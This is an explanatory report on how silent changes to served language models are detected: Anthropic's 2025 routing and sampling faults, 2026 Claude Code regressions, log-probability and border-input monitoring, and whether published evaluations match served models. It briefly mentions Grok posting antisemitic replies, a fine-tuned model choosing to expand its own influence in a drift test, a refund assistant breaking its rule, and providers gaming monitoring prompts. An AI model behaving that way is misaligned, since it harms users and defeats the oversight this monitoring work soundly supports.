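On 5 August, Anthropic began mistakenly sending some short requests for Claude Sonnet 4 to servers configured for an upcoming feature, which would let the model take in up to a million tokens of text at once. These requests got worse replies, and Anthropic doesn't explain why the servers had this effect. One possible reason is that engineers often extend a model to long texts by rescaling how it encodes each token's position, which can make it slightly worse at short texts.

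At first the error affected 0.8% of Sonnet 4 requests. On 29 August, Anthropic made a routine change to its load balancing, the rules that spread requests across servers, that sent many more short requests to the long-context machines. In the worst hour, on 31 August, the error affected 16% of Sonnet 4 requests. Because programmers send many messages, about 30% of Claude Code users had at least one go to the wrong kind of server. Even at 0.8%, a user who sends 45 independently routed messages has a 30% chance of at least one going to the wrong kind.

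The share of requests that were misrouted peaked at 0.18% on Bedrock and stayed below 0.0004% on Vertex AI. A company that tested Sonnet 4 through Vertex AI at the end of August would almost certainly have missed a fault that was common on Anthropic's own API.

The second fault began on 25 August with a wrong setting on the API's TPU servers. A speed optimisation occasionally gave a high probability to tokens that should almost never appear. A reply to an English question might contain a Thai word, and code might contain an obvious syntax error. The fault lasted until 28 August for Opus 4 and Opus 4.1 and until 2 September for Sonnet 4. Stray characters are easy for software to detect, and Anthropic has since added a check for them to its deployment process.

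The third fault was in how the software selected tokens. After the model computes its probabilities, Anthropic's software keeps only the most probable tokens, up to a combined probability of typically 0.99 or 0.999, and draws from those. This method, called top-p sampling, prevents nonsense. To find the top tokens quickly across many chips, the software used an approximate search that could make mistakes about the least probable candidates, where they hardly matter. But a bug in the compiler, which translates code into instructions for the TPU, sometimes made the search return completely wrong results, which could leave out the most probable token.

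In the earlier refund example, the refusing token has a probability of about 95.3% and the agreeing token 4.7%. If the search drops the refusing token, the assistant agrees every time. If that happened on 1% of requests, the violation rate would rise from 4.7% to 5.7%. A tester would need about 8,500 runs before the change and another 8,500 after it to have an 80% chance of detecting that rise. Reading the bad replies would not help much, since they would look like the violations that occur anyway.

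Anthropic had encountered a related problem in December 2024, when the most probable token sometimes disappeared at temperature zero. Two parts of the calculation rounded to different precisions, so they could rank different tokens first. Engineers added a workaround. In August 2025 they fixed the rounding problem itself and removed the workaround, which had also been hiding the compiler bug.

The bug appeared only with certain batch sizes and model configurations. It also depended on which operations ran before and after the search and on whether debugging tools were switched on, so the same prompt could work on one request and fail on the next. A test on a quiet server might never have produced a batch size that triggered it. Anthropic confirmed the bug on Haiku 3.5 and undid the change on Opus 3 after users reported matching problems. It could not reproduce the bug on Sonnet 4 but undid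 the change there too. It then switched to an exact search, which had become fast enough to use.

### When all of a tester's runs reach one server

Anthropic describes its routing as "sticky", meaning that once a request had gone to the wrong server, follow-up requests were likely to go there too. Some users therefore got repeated bad replies while others saw nothing wrong, which made the complaints confusing.

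Sticky routing also undermines repeated testing, because the usual formulas assume independent runs. Suppose 16% of requests go to a faulty server. If the provider routes 20 test runs independently, the chance that at least one reaches the faulty server is 1 − 0.84²⁰, or about 97%. If the first run determines the server for all 20, the chance is 16%. Two testers could run the same test in the same hour and get opposite results, each apparently confirmed by 20 consistent runs.

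The loss of precision can be large. In an invented example, the refund assistant breaks its rule in 5% of runs on a healthy server and 30% on a faulty one, and the average across all customers is 9%. The earlier formula for the variance of a measured rate, $(B + W/K)/n$, applies here with sessions in place of items. $n$ is the number of sessions, each of which stays on one server, and $K$ is the number of runs per session. $B$ is the variance between servers, here 0.0084, and $W$ is the average variance within a server, here 0.0735. All four designs below use 100 runs of one test item.

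| Design | Standard error |
|---|---|
| 1 session of 100 runs | 9.6 points |
| 5 sessions of 20 runs | 4.9 points |
| 20 sessions of 5 runs | 3.4 points |
| 100 sessions of 1 run | 2.9 points |

A hundred runs in one session give only about as much precision as nine independent runs. The tester would probably not notice, because runs on a healthy server would give a rate near 5% with an apparent standard error of 2.2 points. Splitting the same hundred runs into 20 sessions recovers most of the lost precision.

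A new conversation may not reach a new server. Anthropic mentions stickiness only for follow-up requests, but providers have other reasons to send similar requests to the same server. OpenAI routes requests by geography, available capacity and type of chip, and then, within a cluster, by load, context length and whether a server already has part of the request in its cache. Test runs from one office that begin with the same long system prompt could therefore share servers even in separate conversations. Spreading the runs over several accounts, locations and times of day makes this less likely. Timing also matters because the 16% figure applied to a single hour, and the fault was much rarer the week before.

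### Three changes to Claude Code in 2026

Claude Code is a harness that lets a Claude model read and edit a programmer's files and run commands. After weeks of complaints, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the problems to three changes in this software.

| Change | In effect (2026) | Models |
|---|---|---|
| Lower default reasoning effort | 4 March to 7 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
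| Bug that discarded earlier reasoning | 26 March to 10 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6 |
| Instruction to write less | 16 to 20 April | Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 |

The changes also affected Claude Cowork and the Claude Agent SDK, a toolkit for building other agents, but not the API. A tester who calls the API directly sets the reasoning effort, writes the system prompt and manages the conversation history, so none of the three changes would have affected such a test. A tester who made thousands of API runs in late March would have correctly concluded that the model had not changed, while people using Claude Code were getting worse results.

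Anthropic lowered Claude Code's default effort from high to medium because Opus 4.6 sometimes thought for so long that the program seemed frozen. In Anthropic's own tests, medium effort was much faster and slightly less capable on most tasks. A message in the product explained the change. When users complained that Claude Code felt less intelligent, Anthropic made the setting easier to see and change, but most people stayed on medium. Anthropic then restored the high default and gave Opus 4.7 an even higher one.

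Most users keep the default, so a test of a product should use and record it. Other providers also change such settings. According to OpenAI's *Improving GPT‑5.6 Sol in ChatGPT* (2026), the August update added a slider for how much thought goes into each reply and changed the default model for free users to GPT-5.6 Luna.

The bug that discarded reasoning was harder to find. Claude's reasoning from earlier turns normally stays in the conversation history, so that the model can see why it made an edit. Anthropic also caches a processed copy of the conversation to make each new turn cheaper, and deletes it after a period of inactivity. A user who returns later pays to have the whole conversation processed again. InfoQ's *Anthropic Traces Six Weeks of Claude Code Quality Complaints* cites an extreme case from Boris Cherny of the Claude Code team, in which a user resumes a 900,000-token conversation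 after an hour and the next message uses a significant part of their allowance.

To reduce this cost, Anthropic decided to remove old reasoning once when a user resumed a conversation after more than an hour. Because of the bug, the software removed it again on every later turn and kept only the most recent block. If the user sent a message while Claude was using a tool, even the reasoning from the current turn disappeared. Claude kept working with less and less record of why it had chosen its approach, and users saw forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tool. The repeated deletions also made the cached copies useless, which Anthropic thinks is why some users ran out of their allowance sooner than expected.

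A refund assistant with this bug might work out early in a conversation that an order is a week past the return deadline, and refuse the refund. If the customer comes back more than an hour later, the assistant still has its refusal in context but not the reasoning behind it, and may be easier to persuade. A test that runs each conversation without a pause would never trigger the bug, however many runs it included. At least one test item would need a pause that long.

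The third change was one line in the system prompt instructing Claude to limit text between tool calls to 25 words and final answers to 100, unless the task needed more detail. Anthropic tested it for several weeks and saw no harm. During the investigation, engineers used a broader set of evaluations and removed lines from the prompt to measure the effect of each one. One evaluation showed a 3% drop for both Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7.

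Anthropic doesn't say how many evaluations it ran or how precise the 3% is. Twenty independent evaluations, each with a 5% false alarm rate, would have a 64% chance of producing at least one false alarm. But the drop appeared on two models, which makes chance a less likely explanation, and removing the line had little downside, so Anthropic was probably right to act on this evidence. If the 3% means three percentage points, a fairly small test could detect it. With the 200 refund cases from the earlier example, three runs per case before the change and three after would be enough, provided the drop was even across cases. Anthropic's original tests probably didn't include tasks where brevity did harm.

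Changes to a system prompt can have much larger effects. In May 2025, Grok, xAI's chatbot on the social network X, began bringing up "white genocide" in South Africa in replies to unrelated posts. xAI said that someone had changed the bot's prompt without authorisation. In July 2025, Grok posted antisemitic remarks and praised Hitler. xAI blamed an update to the code around the bot, separate from the underlying model, and singled out several instructions, including one not to be afraid of offending people who are politically correct. The update was live for 16 hours. A daily test would have had a two-in-three chance of falling within that time, and a monthly test about a 2% chance. Grok's problems were obvious without statistics, but a 3% drop in coding performance can't be seen in any single conversation.

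### Why Anthropic's own tests missed the problems

Before the 2025 faults, Anthropic relied on benchmarks, safety evaluations, spot checks by engineers and trial releases to small groups of users. Anthropic says its evaluations were too noisy and did not detect the problems users were reporting, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. For example, a coding agent that writes a syntax error may see the error message and correct it, so the final score stays the same. The faults were also rare at first. If 0.8% of requests go to the wrong server and all of them fail, the average score on a test falls by at most 0.8 points.

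Anthropic's privacy rules also slowed the investigation. They limit engineers' access to conversations, particularly those that users have not sent in as feedback, so engineers often could not examine the replies users complained about. Because each fault had its own symptoms and affected each platform at a different rate, the reports did not point to a single cause.

In 2026 the main difficulty was that Anthropic's staff and customers were not using quite the same product. Many employees used a version of Claude Code for testing new features, and an internal experiment with message queues made the reasoning bug harder to reproduce. An unrelated change to how Claude Code displays reasoning suppressed the bug in most command-line sessions, even when staff tested the public version. The faulty code had passed human and automated reviews and several kinds of automated test. Engineers took more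 than a week to find and confirm the cause.

Anthropic later ran its automated code reviewer on the faulty code changes. With access to the related code, Opus 4.7 found the bug but Opus 4.6 did not. This is encouraging but limited evidence, because it covers one known bug and doesn't show how many false alarms the reviewer would raise in daily use.

After the 2025 faults, Anthropic said it would run evaluations continuously on its production systems and had developed new ones that were better at telling a working system from a broken one. These measures suit server faults, but they would not necessarily have caught the problems of 2026, which arose in the software between the user and the API. In response, Anthropic promised that more of its staff would use the exact public version of Claude Code. It also said it would run a broad set of evaluations on each model for every change to the system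 prompt, and that any change that might reduce capability would have a trial period and then be introduced gradually.

### What users' complaints contributed

Users noticed both episodes before Anthropic understood them. In early August 2025 their reports looked like normal variation in feedback, but by the end of the month they had become so frequent and persistent that Anthropic began investigating. Complaints rose sharply on 29 August, the day of the load-balancing change, but the company did not immediately connect the two. In 2026, Anthropic said it was able to find and fix the problems because users had sent in feedback or posted specific, reproducible examples.

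Many users were angry about how long this took. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline*, reports that Anthropic had at first implied that nothing was wrong and that users were largely to blame. Some users felt "gaslit", and several said they had cancelled their subscriptions. Many people also speculated that Anthropic was short of computing power and was rationing it by making Claude worse. The company told Nolan that demand had stretched its infrastructure, but that the problems in Claude Code had specific technical causes, which it had documented in full.

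Anthropic said in 2025 that it never reduces quality because of demand, time of day or server load, and in 2026 that it never intentionally degrades its models. The reasoning bug is fairly consistent with these statements, because it forced the servers to process conversations again on every turn and so was unlikely to be a way to save computing power. The lower default effort is harder to reconcile with them. Anthropic made that change deliberately, knowing that it would make Claude Code slightly less capable, so the 2026 statement holds only if "models" excludes the product's settings. Anthropic said the reason was speed, but lower effort also uses less computing power, and outsiders cannot tell how much that influenced the decision.

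The users were right that Claude Code had got worse, but some of the evidence offered at the time was weak. Nolan cites figures from the security company Veracode as a sign of the decline. Opus 4.7 introduced a vulnerability in 52% of coding tasks, compared with 51% for Opus 4.1 and 50% for Sonnet 4.5. These are nearly identical scores from different models, so they show nothing about what happened to Claude Code between March and April. The chief executive of another security company said his team had measured a 47% drop in the quality of Claude's code, but this is hard to compare with Anthropic's 3% without knowing the tasks and how they were scored.

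Anthropic removed the length instructions from the prompt, but InfoQ reports that a Reddit user "independently confirmed" that they were still there. The phrases the user quoted, such as "short and concise", do not come from the line Anthropic removed. The user may well have found other instructions that encourage brevity, but this does not show that Anthropic failed to undo its change. Other Reddit users complained that Claude Code passes tasks to Haiku, a cheaper model, more often than they expected, and that they could see this only in detailed logs. Passing tasks to Haiku would also affect quality, even if Anthropic had changed nothing.

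Stella Laurenzo did the most careful work by a user, an audit of 6,852 Claude Code session files containing 234,760 tool calls. InfoQ reports that Claude had shifted from studying the code first to editing it straight away, and that its reasoning had become shallower. Counting logged actions is much better than relying on impressions, and the results match the causes that Anthropic later found. But a programmer's tasks also change from month to month, and harder or more repetitive work could change the same counts. To separate the two explanations, someone would have to run the same tasks on the old and new versions of Claude Code.

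A provider's own notice can leave it unclear whether a model's answers have got worse. On 27 October 2026, OpenAI posted *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026) on its status page, listing three affected parts of its API. The first update gave no cause, and "degraded performance" on a status page can mean slow or failed requests as easily as worse answers. A customer with saved results from the week before could have rerun the same items and compared the results.

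## Watching 189 model endpoints for unannounced changes

Rerunning saved test items is a good way to check a suspected change, but it is too expensive to do every hour. Chauvin and colleagues mention DailyBench, a project that ran a benchmark on five models four times a day and closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day. Their own method, log-probability tracking, would cost about 14 cents a year at GPT-4.1's prices. They used it to check 189 endpoints every hour for more than four months in 2025. An endpoint is one model served by one provider, so the same Llama model at two companies counts as two.

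### One letter in, one token out

Some APIs return each token along with the log-probabilities of the 5 to 20 most likely candidates. A log-probability is the natural logarithm of a token's probability at temperature 1, so a probability of 50% becomes −0.69. These values vary slightly between identical requests because of the rounding effects described earlier, but they stay close to a stable average.

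The tester sends the single letter "x", requests one token of output, and repeats this $N$ times in each of two periods. For each candidate token $i$, the tester averages the log-probabilities within each period to get $\bar a_i^{(1)}$ and $\bar a_i^{(2)}$. The test statistic is the average absolute difference over all $n$ tokens that appeared:

$$S = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\left|\bar a_i^{(1)} - \bar a_i^{(2)}\right|$$

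If a token is missing from one request's list, the tester fills in the lowest value on that list, since the true value can't be higher. In an invented example with three tokens and ten requests in each period, the averages might be:

| Token | March | April | Absolute difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Hello" | −0.50 | −0.56 | 0.06 |
| "It" | −1.20 | −1.10 | 0.10 |
| "X" | −2.40 | −2.45 | 0.05 |

Here $S$ is 0.21/3, or 0.07. To check whether chance could produce a value this large, the tester pools the 20 requests, repeatedly splits them at random into two groups of ten, and recomputes $S$ for each split. If only 3 of 1,000 random splits give 0.07 or more, the p-value is 0.003, and the tester concludes that something has changed. This method, called a permutation test, needs no assumption about the shape of the noise.

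Log-probabilities contain far more information than the tokens alone. In this example, the probability of "Hello" fell from 60.7% to 57.1%. A tester who saw only the model's output tokens would need about 3,000 requests in each period to have an 80% chance of detecting that fall.

A single arbitrary letter is enough of a prompt to detect changes because most changes to a model alter weights that it uses for every prompt. Chauvin and colleagues compared prompts of different lengths and found that the longest, at 33 tokens, worked only slightly better than "x".

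### A benchmark of small changes

The researchers built a benchmark called TinyChange to measure how small a change the method can detect. They made 58 altered versions of each of five open models, which had 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, for a total of 290 variants. They fine-tuned some versions on between 1 and 512 real conversations, and altered others by adding random noise to the weights or setting some of them to zero. They mixed their test prompts with other traffic to produce realistic rounding noise.

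They compared log-probability tracking with two alternatives. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions and compares the share of correct answers to each. The other is Model Equality Testing, for which Gao, Liang and Guestrin (2024), in *Model Equality Testing*, compare whole replies. They count the positions at which two replies have the same token, then combine the average counts:

$$D = \bar k_{\text{old,old}} + \bar k_{\text{new,new}} - 2\,\bar k_{\text{old,new}}$$

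Suppose two replies from the same period match at 12 positions on average, but an old reply and a new one match at only 10. The distance is then 12 + 12 − 2 × 10, or 4. If nothing had changed, the distance would be close to zero. A permutation test again gives the p-value.

The table gives each method's AUC, which is the chance that a comparison between a model and its altered version scores higher than a comparison of the model with itself. Guessing would give an AUC of 0.5, and a perfect method would give 1.

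| Method | AUC (95% interval) | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log-probability tracking | 0.915 (0.864 to 0.958) | $0.14 |
| Multiple-choice questions | 0.878 (0.802 to 0.944) | $332 |
| Model Equality Testing | 0.670 (0.612 to 0.731) | $146 |

The first two intervals overlap, so log-probability tracking may not be much more accurate than the multiple-choice test, but it is more than 2,000 times cheaper. These costs are for one reply per prompt per hour. Each test compares ten replies with ten others, so at that rate it needs 20 hours of data.

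Model Equality Testing does badly here partly because TinyChange contains many very small changes. It reached an AUC of 0.9 only when half the weights were set to zero, whereas log-probability tracking reached that score with at most one weight in 1,024 set to zero. On the larger changes that Gao and colleagues had in mind, such as storing the weights at lower precision or adding a watermark, their test had a median detection rate of 77.4% with ten replies per prompt. It nearly always detected a swap between unrelated models.

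All three methods had trouble detecting changes made with LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that uses fewer computing resources because it trains only a small set of added weights. Each LoRA step changes a model much less than a step of ordinary fine-tuning does. In the smallest model, 256 LoRA steps changed the weights about as much as one ordinary step.

The benchmark probably makes detection look somewhat easier than it is in practice, because the researchers ran all the models on one type of GPU, while a commercial service may send successive requests to different types of chip.

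### What the monitoring found

For the field study, Chauvin and colleagues used a much stricter criterion than a small p-value. They computed $S$ between neighbouring windows of 24 hourly responses and reported a change only if $S$ was above 1.0 and exceeded the endpoint's recent average by at least 12 standard deviations. The second condition prevented false alarms on noisy endpoints.

An average difference of 1.0 means that the tokens' probabilities typically changed by a factor of about 2.7. The difference of 0.07 in the example above would not have triggered an alarm, however small its p-value. The field study could therefore detect only large shifts, although the same method could detect a single step of fine-tuning in the laboratory.

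It found 37 suspected changes on 29 endpoints at 7 of the 10 providers. It observed each endpoint for about 12 weeks on average, or 42.8 endpoint-years in total, which gives a rate of 0.86 changes per endpoint per year. Fireworks had the highest rate, with 9 changes in 4.1 endpoint-years, while OpenAI had no changes in 6.9 endpoint-years. If changes on different endpoints are independent, OpenAI's result is compatible, by the rule of three, with a true rate of up to about 0.43 a year, half the overall average.

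Of the 37 changes, 34 affected models with publicly available weights. A large majority was to be expected, because about 80% of the endpoints belonged to companies other than OpenAI, xAI and Azure, and those companies mostly host open models. Chauvin and colleagues find the result notable because users might expect such models to be more stable, and it does show that published weights don't guarantee a stable service. A customer can check that the published weights haven't changed since last month, but the company hosting the model may still have changed how it runs them.

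The researchers had no independent record of real changes to check their alarms against. They asked some providers about earlier suspected changes in June and July 2025. xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius said they could not share details, though Nebius added that it makes changes regularly. This makes it plausible that many of the alarms were real, but does not confirm any of them.

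In one case on Chutes, the returned tokens changed while their probabilities stayed the same. The researchers think this was a superficial change to the tokenizer, the software that converts between text and tokens.

Providers can also make this kind of monitoring harder, deliberately or not. On 24 September 2025, OpenAI began to require at least 16 output tokens for GPT-4.1 models used through OpenRouter, a service that gives access to many providers. OpenAI did not add this minimum to its own API. A provider that wanted to hide a change could recognise the monitoring prompt and return stored answers.

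### When a service returns only text

Only 164 (23%) of the 710 OpenRouter endpoints that responded returned log-probabilities. For the rest, *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) introduces Black-Box Border Input Tracking (B3IT), which needs only the output token. It uses border inputs, which are prompts for which the two most likely tokens have almost exactly the same probability.

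Lowering the temperature makes such a prompt extremely sensitive. If the logits of the two leading tokens differ by $d$, and no other token has a real chance, the softmax formula gives the leader a probability of

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{-d/T}}$$

Suppose an update changes $d$ from 0 to 0.01. At temperature 1, the leading token's probability rises from 50% to only 50.25%, but at temperature 0.001 it rises to 99.995%. For an ordinary prompt with a gap of 3, the same update would make no visible difference at a low temperature, because the model outputs the leading token practically every time before and after the update. The paper proves more generally that, as the temperature approaches zero, the signal from a small change grows without limit relative to the sampling noise when two or more tokens tie for the lead, and disappears when a single token leads.

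Rounding creates exact ties, which would otherwise be almost impossible. These are the same near-ties that make replies vary at temperature zero. To find them, the researchers send each random one-token prompt three times at that temperature and keep the prompts that produce different answers.

The test then samples each of five border inputs 50 times to record its normal behaviour, and later checks each one with three new samples. If an update has broken the tie, the same token appears every time. One border input would be unreliable, because three samples from an evenly tied input agree 25% of the time even without a change. The chance that this happens for all five inputs is about 0.1%, assuming the samples are independent.

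On an expanded version of TinyChange with nine models, B3IT reached an AUC of 0.9 for $2.20 a year. The best text-only alternative, Model Equality Testing at temperature zero, needed $67 to reach 0.88. On the cheap commercial endpoints that the researchers monitored, hourly checks would cost an average of 52 cents a year.

Daily monitoring of 53 endpoints for 23 days revealed eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirmed one of them. The company had redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a different model with 14 billion parameters. It had announced this change, but a customer who didn't read the changelog could have kept using the old name without knowing that requests were going to another model.

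B3IT does not work on every endpoint. The researchers searched 131 endpoints and found border inputs on 78% of them. Two endpoints hid the model's reasoning, so the first token was not visible. The method also needs a very low temperature, so it is hard to use on the newest OpenAI and Anthropic models that do not let the tester set the temperature. After detecting a change, the tester may have to find new border inputs, because the old ones may no longer produce ties.

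*Behavioral Fingerprints for LLM Endpoint Stability and Identity* (Leshin, Shah and colleagues, 2026) avoids that search by using the same prompts for every model, but each check needs 800 short requests. The system detected most deliberate changes at the next check, but it took 18 checks to detect a drop in temperature from 0.7 to 0.6.

### Does the change matter to users?

These methods detect changes in a model's output, but these may make no difference to a refund assistant. In December 2025, Leshin and colleagues' system raised an alarm about a model hosted by Parasail, which confirmed that it had switched to another hardware provider after a machine failed. The switch may not have affected any answer that a customer would care about.

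Changes to the serving system are also too common for each one to justify a full retest. In *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, Ristea and Mavroudis (2026) collected 69,600 values of a label that OpenAI attached to replies to identify the server configuration. Over two months, requests to each of six model names returned between 37 and 223 different labels, even when the name referred to a fixed snapshot. One of those snapshots, the August 2024 version of GPT-4o, had shown no detectable change in Chauvin and colleagues' monitoring the year before. The periods differ, but the results suggest that the configuration label can change often while the model's probabilities stay fairly stable.

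The size of a detected change is only a rough guide to its importance. When Gao and colleagues compared providers' versions of the same models on programming problems, the distance between their replies explained about 39% of the variation in how much their accuracy differed. Some pairs of versions worded their replies very differently but had similar scores, often because both gave wrong answers in different ways.

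Whether a change to a hidden system prompt should raise an alarm depends on why someone is monitoring the model. In *AgentProv*, Wang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) added system prompts to unchanged models, and Model Equality Testing wrongly reported a different model in 67% of cases. Their own method, which offers the model several equivalent tools, such as three calendar programs, and compares how often it picks each one, had an error rate of 7%. That makes it clearly better for checking whether a reseller has substituted a cheaper model. But a company that depends on the model's behaviour could miss a problem if its method ignores system prompts, since the prompt alone can make a chatbot offensive or less helpful.

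All these methods can also miss changes that matter. If a provider starts to block more requests about medicines, a test that sends only the letter "x" won't detect it. A fault that affects only long conversations won't appear in a one-token test, and a change to the harness won't appear in any test that bypasses it.

Faults that affect a small share of requests are hard to detect because averaging dilutes them. Suppose 16% of requests go to a faulty server, as in the worst hour of Anthropic's 2025 misrouting. For the average difference to reach 1.0, the log-probabilities on the faulty server would have to differ by about 6, so the tokens' probabilities would typically change by a factor of around 500. The field study's alarm would almost certainly have missed a milder fault.

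### Testing the behaviour directly

A behavioural regression test is the comparison described earlier, which uses the same items before and after a change. The company can turn Model Equality Testing into such a test by comparing whether each reply breaks a rule instead of comparing its tokens. This makes it much less sensitive to changes in general, because two systems can write very different replies and still break the rule equally often. But any difference it finds is directly relevant to the company.

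*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests whose outcome (such as answering, refusing or passing the case to a person) differs between two versions. A different outcome may be an improvement, so the paper uses the measure to find requests that need a closer look. The measure misses changes within an outcome, such as a refusal that now gives the customer the wrong deadline. It also counts differences caused by random sampling. If an unchanged assistant wrongly pays out in 5% of runs on a request, two runs will differ 9.5% of the time.

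Behavioural tests cost far more than log-probability tracking. The earlier plan of 200 refund cases with ten runs each could detect an even change of 1.5 percentage points. If each conversation uses 3,000 input tokens and 500 output tokens, one round costs about $30 at the prices in Chauvin and colleagues' comparison, excluding the cost of a judge. The same $30 would pay for more than 200 years of hourly log-probability tracking.

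Small behavioural tests are cheaper to run but may detect only large changes. In *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models*, a test with 30 questions, each in six wordings, could detect shifts no smaller than about 3 points. For a test with 35 harmful requests, each in one wording, the smallest detectable shift was 11 to 23 points. Halving that limit would take four times as many questions.

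A behavioural test can also miss a change in the weights if it uses the wrong settings. The same paper fine-tuned a small reasoning model on medical advice, three quarters of it subtly harmful. With reasoning on, the model chose to expand its own resources or influence no more often than a version trained only on good advice, but with reasoning off, its share of acceptable answers was 30 points lower. A company that tested only with reasoning on would have found no problem, and could then have caused one by turning reasoning off to save money. The fine-tuning used more than ten times as many examples as the largest TinyChange variant, so a log-probability test would probably have detected it, but could not have shown what was wrong.

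Chauvin and colleagues suggest running their cheap test often and investigating further when it raises an alarm. A company with a refund assistant would then rerun its refund cases after each alarm. It should also rerun them at regular intervals even without an alarm, because a changed filter or a fault in its own harness could lead to forbidden refunds without affecting the model's answer to "x".

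## Can a published evaluation be tied to the model being served?

Few companies can test a model's advice on bioweapons themselves, so they rely on the results in the provider's system card, the safety report that accompanies a new model. Those results are useful to companies only if they apply to the model that answers their customers. Abraham and Bucknall call the link between the evaluation and the served model a chain of custody, after the records of who has handled a piece of evidence. To establish it, an outsider has to connect the model name the API returns, the snapshot the provider evaluated and the content policy that applies to that snapshot.

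The Silent Updates Scorecard, published in August 2026, checks for links between published evaluations and the models being served. Its 29 questions cover subjects such as version names, changelogs, the retirement of old models and the traceability of safety evaluations. They were applied to nine companies that serve their own models: OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI, Mistral, DeepSeek, Cohere and AI21. Four more questions covered seven hosting services, including AWS Bedrock, Azure OpenAI and Replicate.

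One person did the scoring from public documents, terms of service and ordinary API access, and recorded a web address, a date and a quotation for each score. When current pages were not enough, the researchers used archived copies up to a year old. If all nine companies scored zero on a question, the researchers searched for counterexamples.

The average score was 16.4 out of 37 points, or 44.4%. OpenAI had the most points (23) and Meta the fewest (8), though Meta's API was partly behind a waiting list, which limited what the rater could check. The results on individual questions are more informative than the totals:

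| What an outsider can find | Companies |
|---|---|
| API model names with a version or date | 9 of 9 |
| Safety results with numbers | 7 of 9 |
| Documentation of a snapshot name that customers can pin | 5 of 9 |
| A list of the snapshots that aliases currently point to | 2 of 9 |
| A safety evaluation that names the exact snapshot tested | 1 of 9 |
| The snapshot behind the company's own chatbot | 0 of 7 |
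| A content policy for a specific model version | 0 of 9 |
| A way to verify that the served system is the evaluated one | 0 of 9 |

Even thorough documentation may not tie an evaluation to the model being served. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5 is about forty pages long and gives safety scores for "gpt-5-main" and "gpt-5-thinking", but it does not specify which snapshot produced them. Readers therefore cannot tell from the card whether the scores apply to gpt-5-2025-08-07, a snapshot offered in the API.

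Anthropic comes closest to tying its published evaluations to the model it serves. Its card for Claude Opus 4.7 states that the evaluations used the final released snapshot, and the model's API name refers to one fixed version. However, some of the figures for dangerous capabilities are the highest results across several internal versions, including some without safeguards.

The zero in the last row depends on how strictly one reads the question. Abraham and Bucknall gave no credit because no outsider can check that the weights, system prompt and filters in service match those in the evaluation, and on that stricter reading the zero is well supported. But the scoring notes require only that public information connect the API model to a particular evaluation, which is arguably true of Opus 4.7.

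A co-author checked whether the evidence justified each score but did not score the companies independently, so nobody knows how often two raters would disagree. The paper also has inconsistent counts of the companies that document changes in the behaviour of existing models, with four in the text but three of nine in the code beside it. A one-point change would move the average by only 0.3 percentage points but could change the ranking. Cohere has one point fewer than OpenAI but a slightly higher percentage (62.9% against 62.2%), because two questions about chatbots did not apply to it.

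### One name, ten releases

The model name deepseek-chat has referred to several different models. DeepSeek's *Change Log* (2026) lists ten releases under it between 17 May 2024 and 1 December 2025, or about one every two months. One of them, V3.1-Terminus, lasted seven days. A customer who began a two-week evaluation of deepseek-chat on the day that version came out would have tested two models and reported the results as if they came from one.

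DeepSeek published a version and a date for each of these updates, so they were not silent by Abraham and Bucknall's definition. But a customer could not have learned much from the log about how the model behaves. Most of the ten entries describe better benchmark scores, writing or tool use, and none mentions a change in what the model refuses.

Even a more specific name did not stay tied to one model. DeepSeek introduced deepseek-v4-flash in 2026 and put a retrained model behind that name on 31 July. On 10 September it retired the retrained model and temporarily redirected the name to V4.1 Flash, which has a new architecture. A company that used deepseek-v4-flash from June to late September therefore used three different models without changing its software.

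The hosting service Replicate instead identifies each deployment by a content hash, a short code computed from a file's contents that changes if even one bit of the file changes. Replicate also keeps old versions available, so an evaluator who records the hash can request the same version months later. Abraham and Bucknall reasonably take this as proof that providers could tie an evaluation to a fixed version. Unless customers can inspect the files, they still have to trust that Replicate runs the version they request. A company that keeps its weights secret could still publish their hash, and a regulator with access to the files could then check it.

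### What can change under a fixed name

A snapshot name fixes the weights but not the rest of the system, as Anthropic's server faults of August 2025 showed. The same model can also behave differently at different hosts. Azure OpenAI applies a default content filter that OpenAI's own API lacks, so a refusal rate measured through one service may be wrong for the other. Together AI discloses that it serves OpenAI's open model gpt-oss-120b in a 4-bit number format, while Groq does not disclose the precision it uses for the same weights. Together AI was the only one of the seven hosts to publish its precision.

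Hosts also retire models at different times. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own API on 20 April 2026, but AWS Bedrock listed it until 10 September. Between those dates, a customer on Bedrock could not have compared the model's replies with those from Anthropic's API.

Fully tying a published evaluation to the model being served would therefore require an identifier for the whole configuration, including the system prompt, filters, routing rules and numerical precision. Outsiders can use the methods described in the previous section to detect that something has changed, but those methods can't show which published evaluation still applies.

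### What European law requires after release

The EU AI Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect on 2 August 2025. A year later the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises these models, gained the power to enforce them. The Office can demand documents, obtain access to models for evaluation, order corrective measures and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher (Wilson Sonsini, 2026). Enforcement began with new models and starts in 2027 for older ones, according to SCL's *EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice now available* (2025). The EU has postponed its rules for high-risk AI systems to December 2027 and August 2028, but the delay does not directly affect the Office's powers over general-purpose models (Lawfare, *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?*).

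The details are in a voluntary code of practice. Signatories commit to keeping their model documentation up to date, and those with the most advanced models take on further duties under the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*. For signatories, the Commission focuses its enforcement on whether they follow the code. PPC Land reported that Meta declined to sign it.

Under that chapter, a provider writes a report for the AI Office explaining why the model's risks are acceptable. It must update the report if it has reasonable grounds to believe that something has materially undermined this explanation. Possible causes include further training, new tools and more computation per reply. If the cause is a deliberate change, the provider must finish a new risk assessment and the updated report before releasing the change. The provider must also update the reports for its most capable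 models at least every six months, with some exceptions, such as when their capabilities and tendencies have not changed. Each update includes a changelog with a version number and a date.

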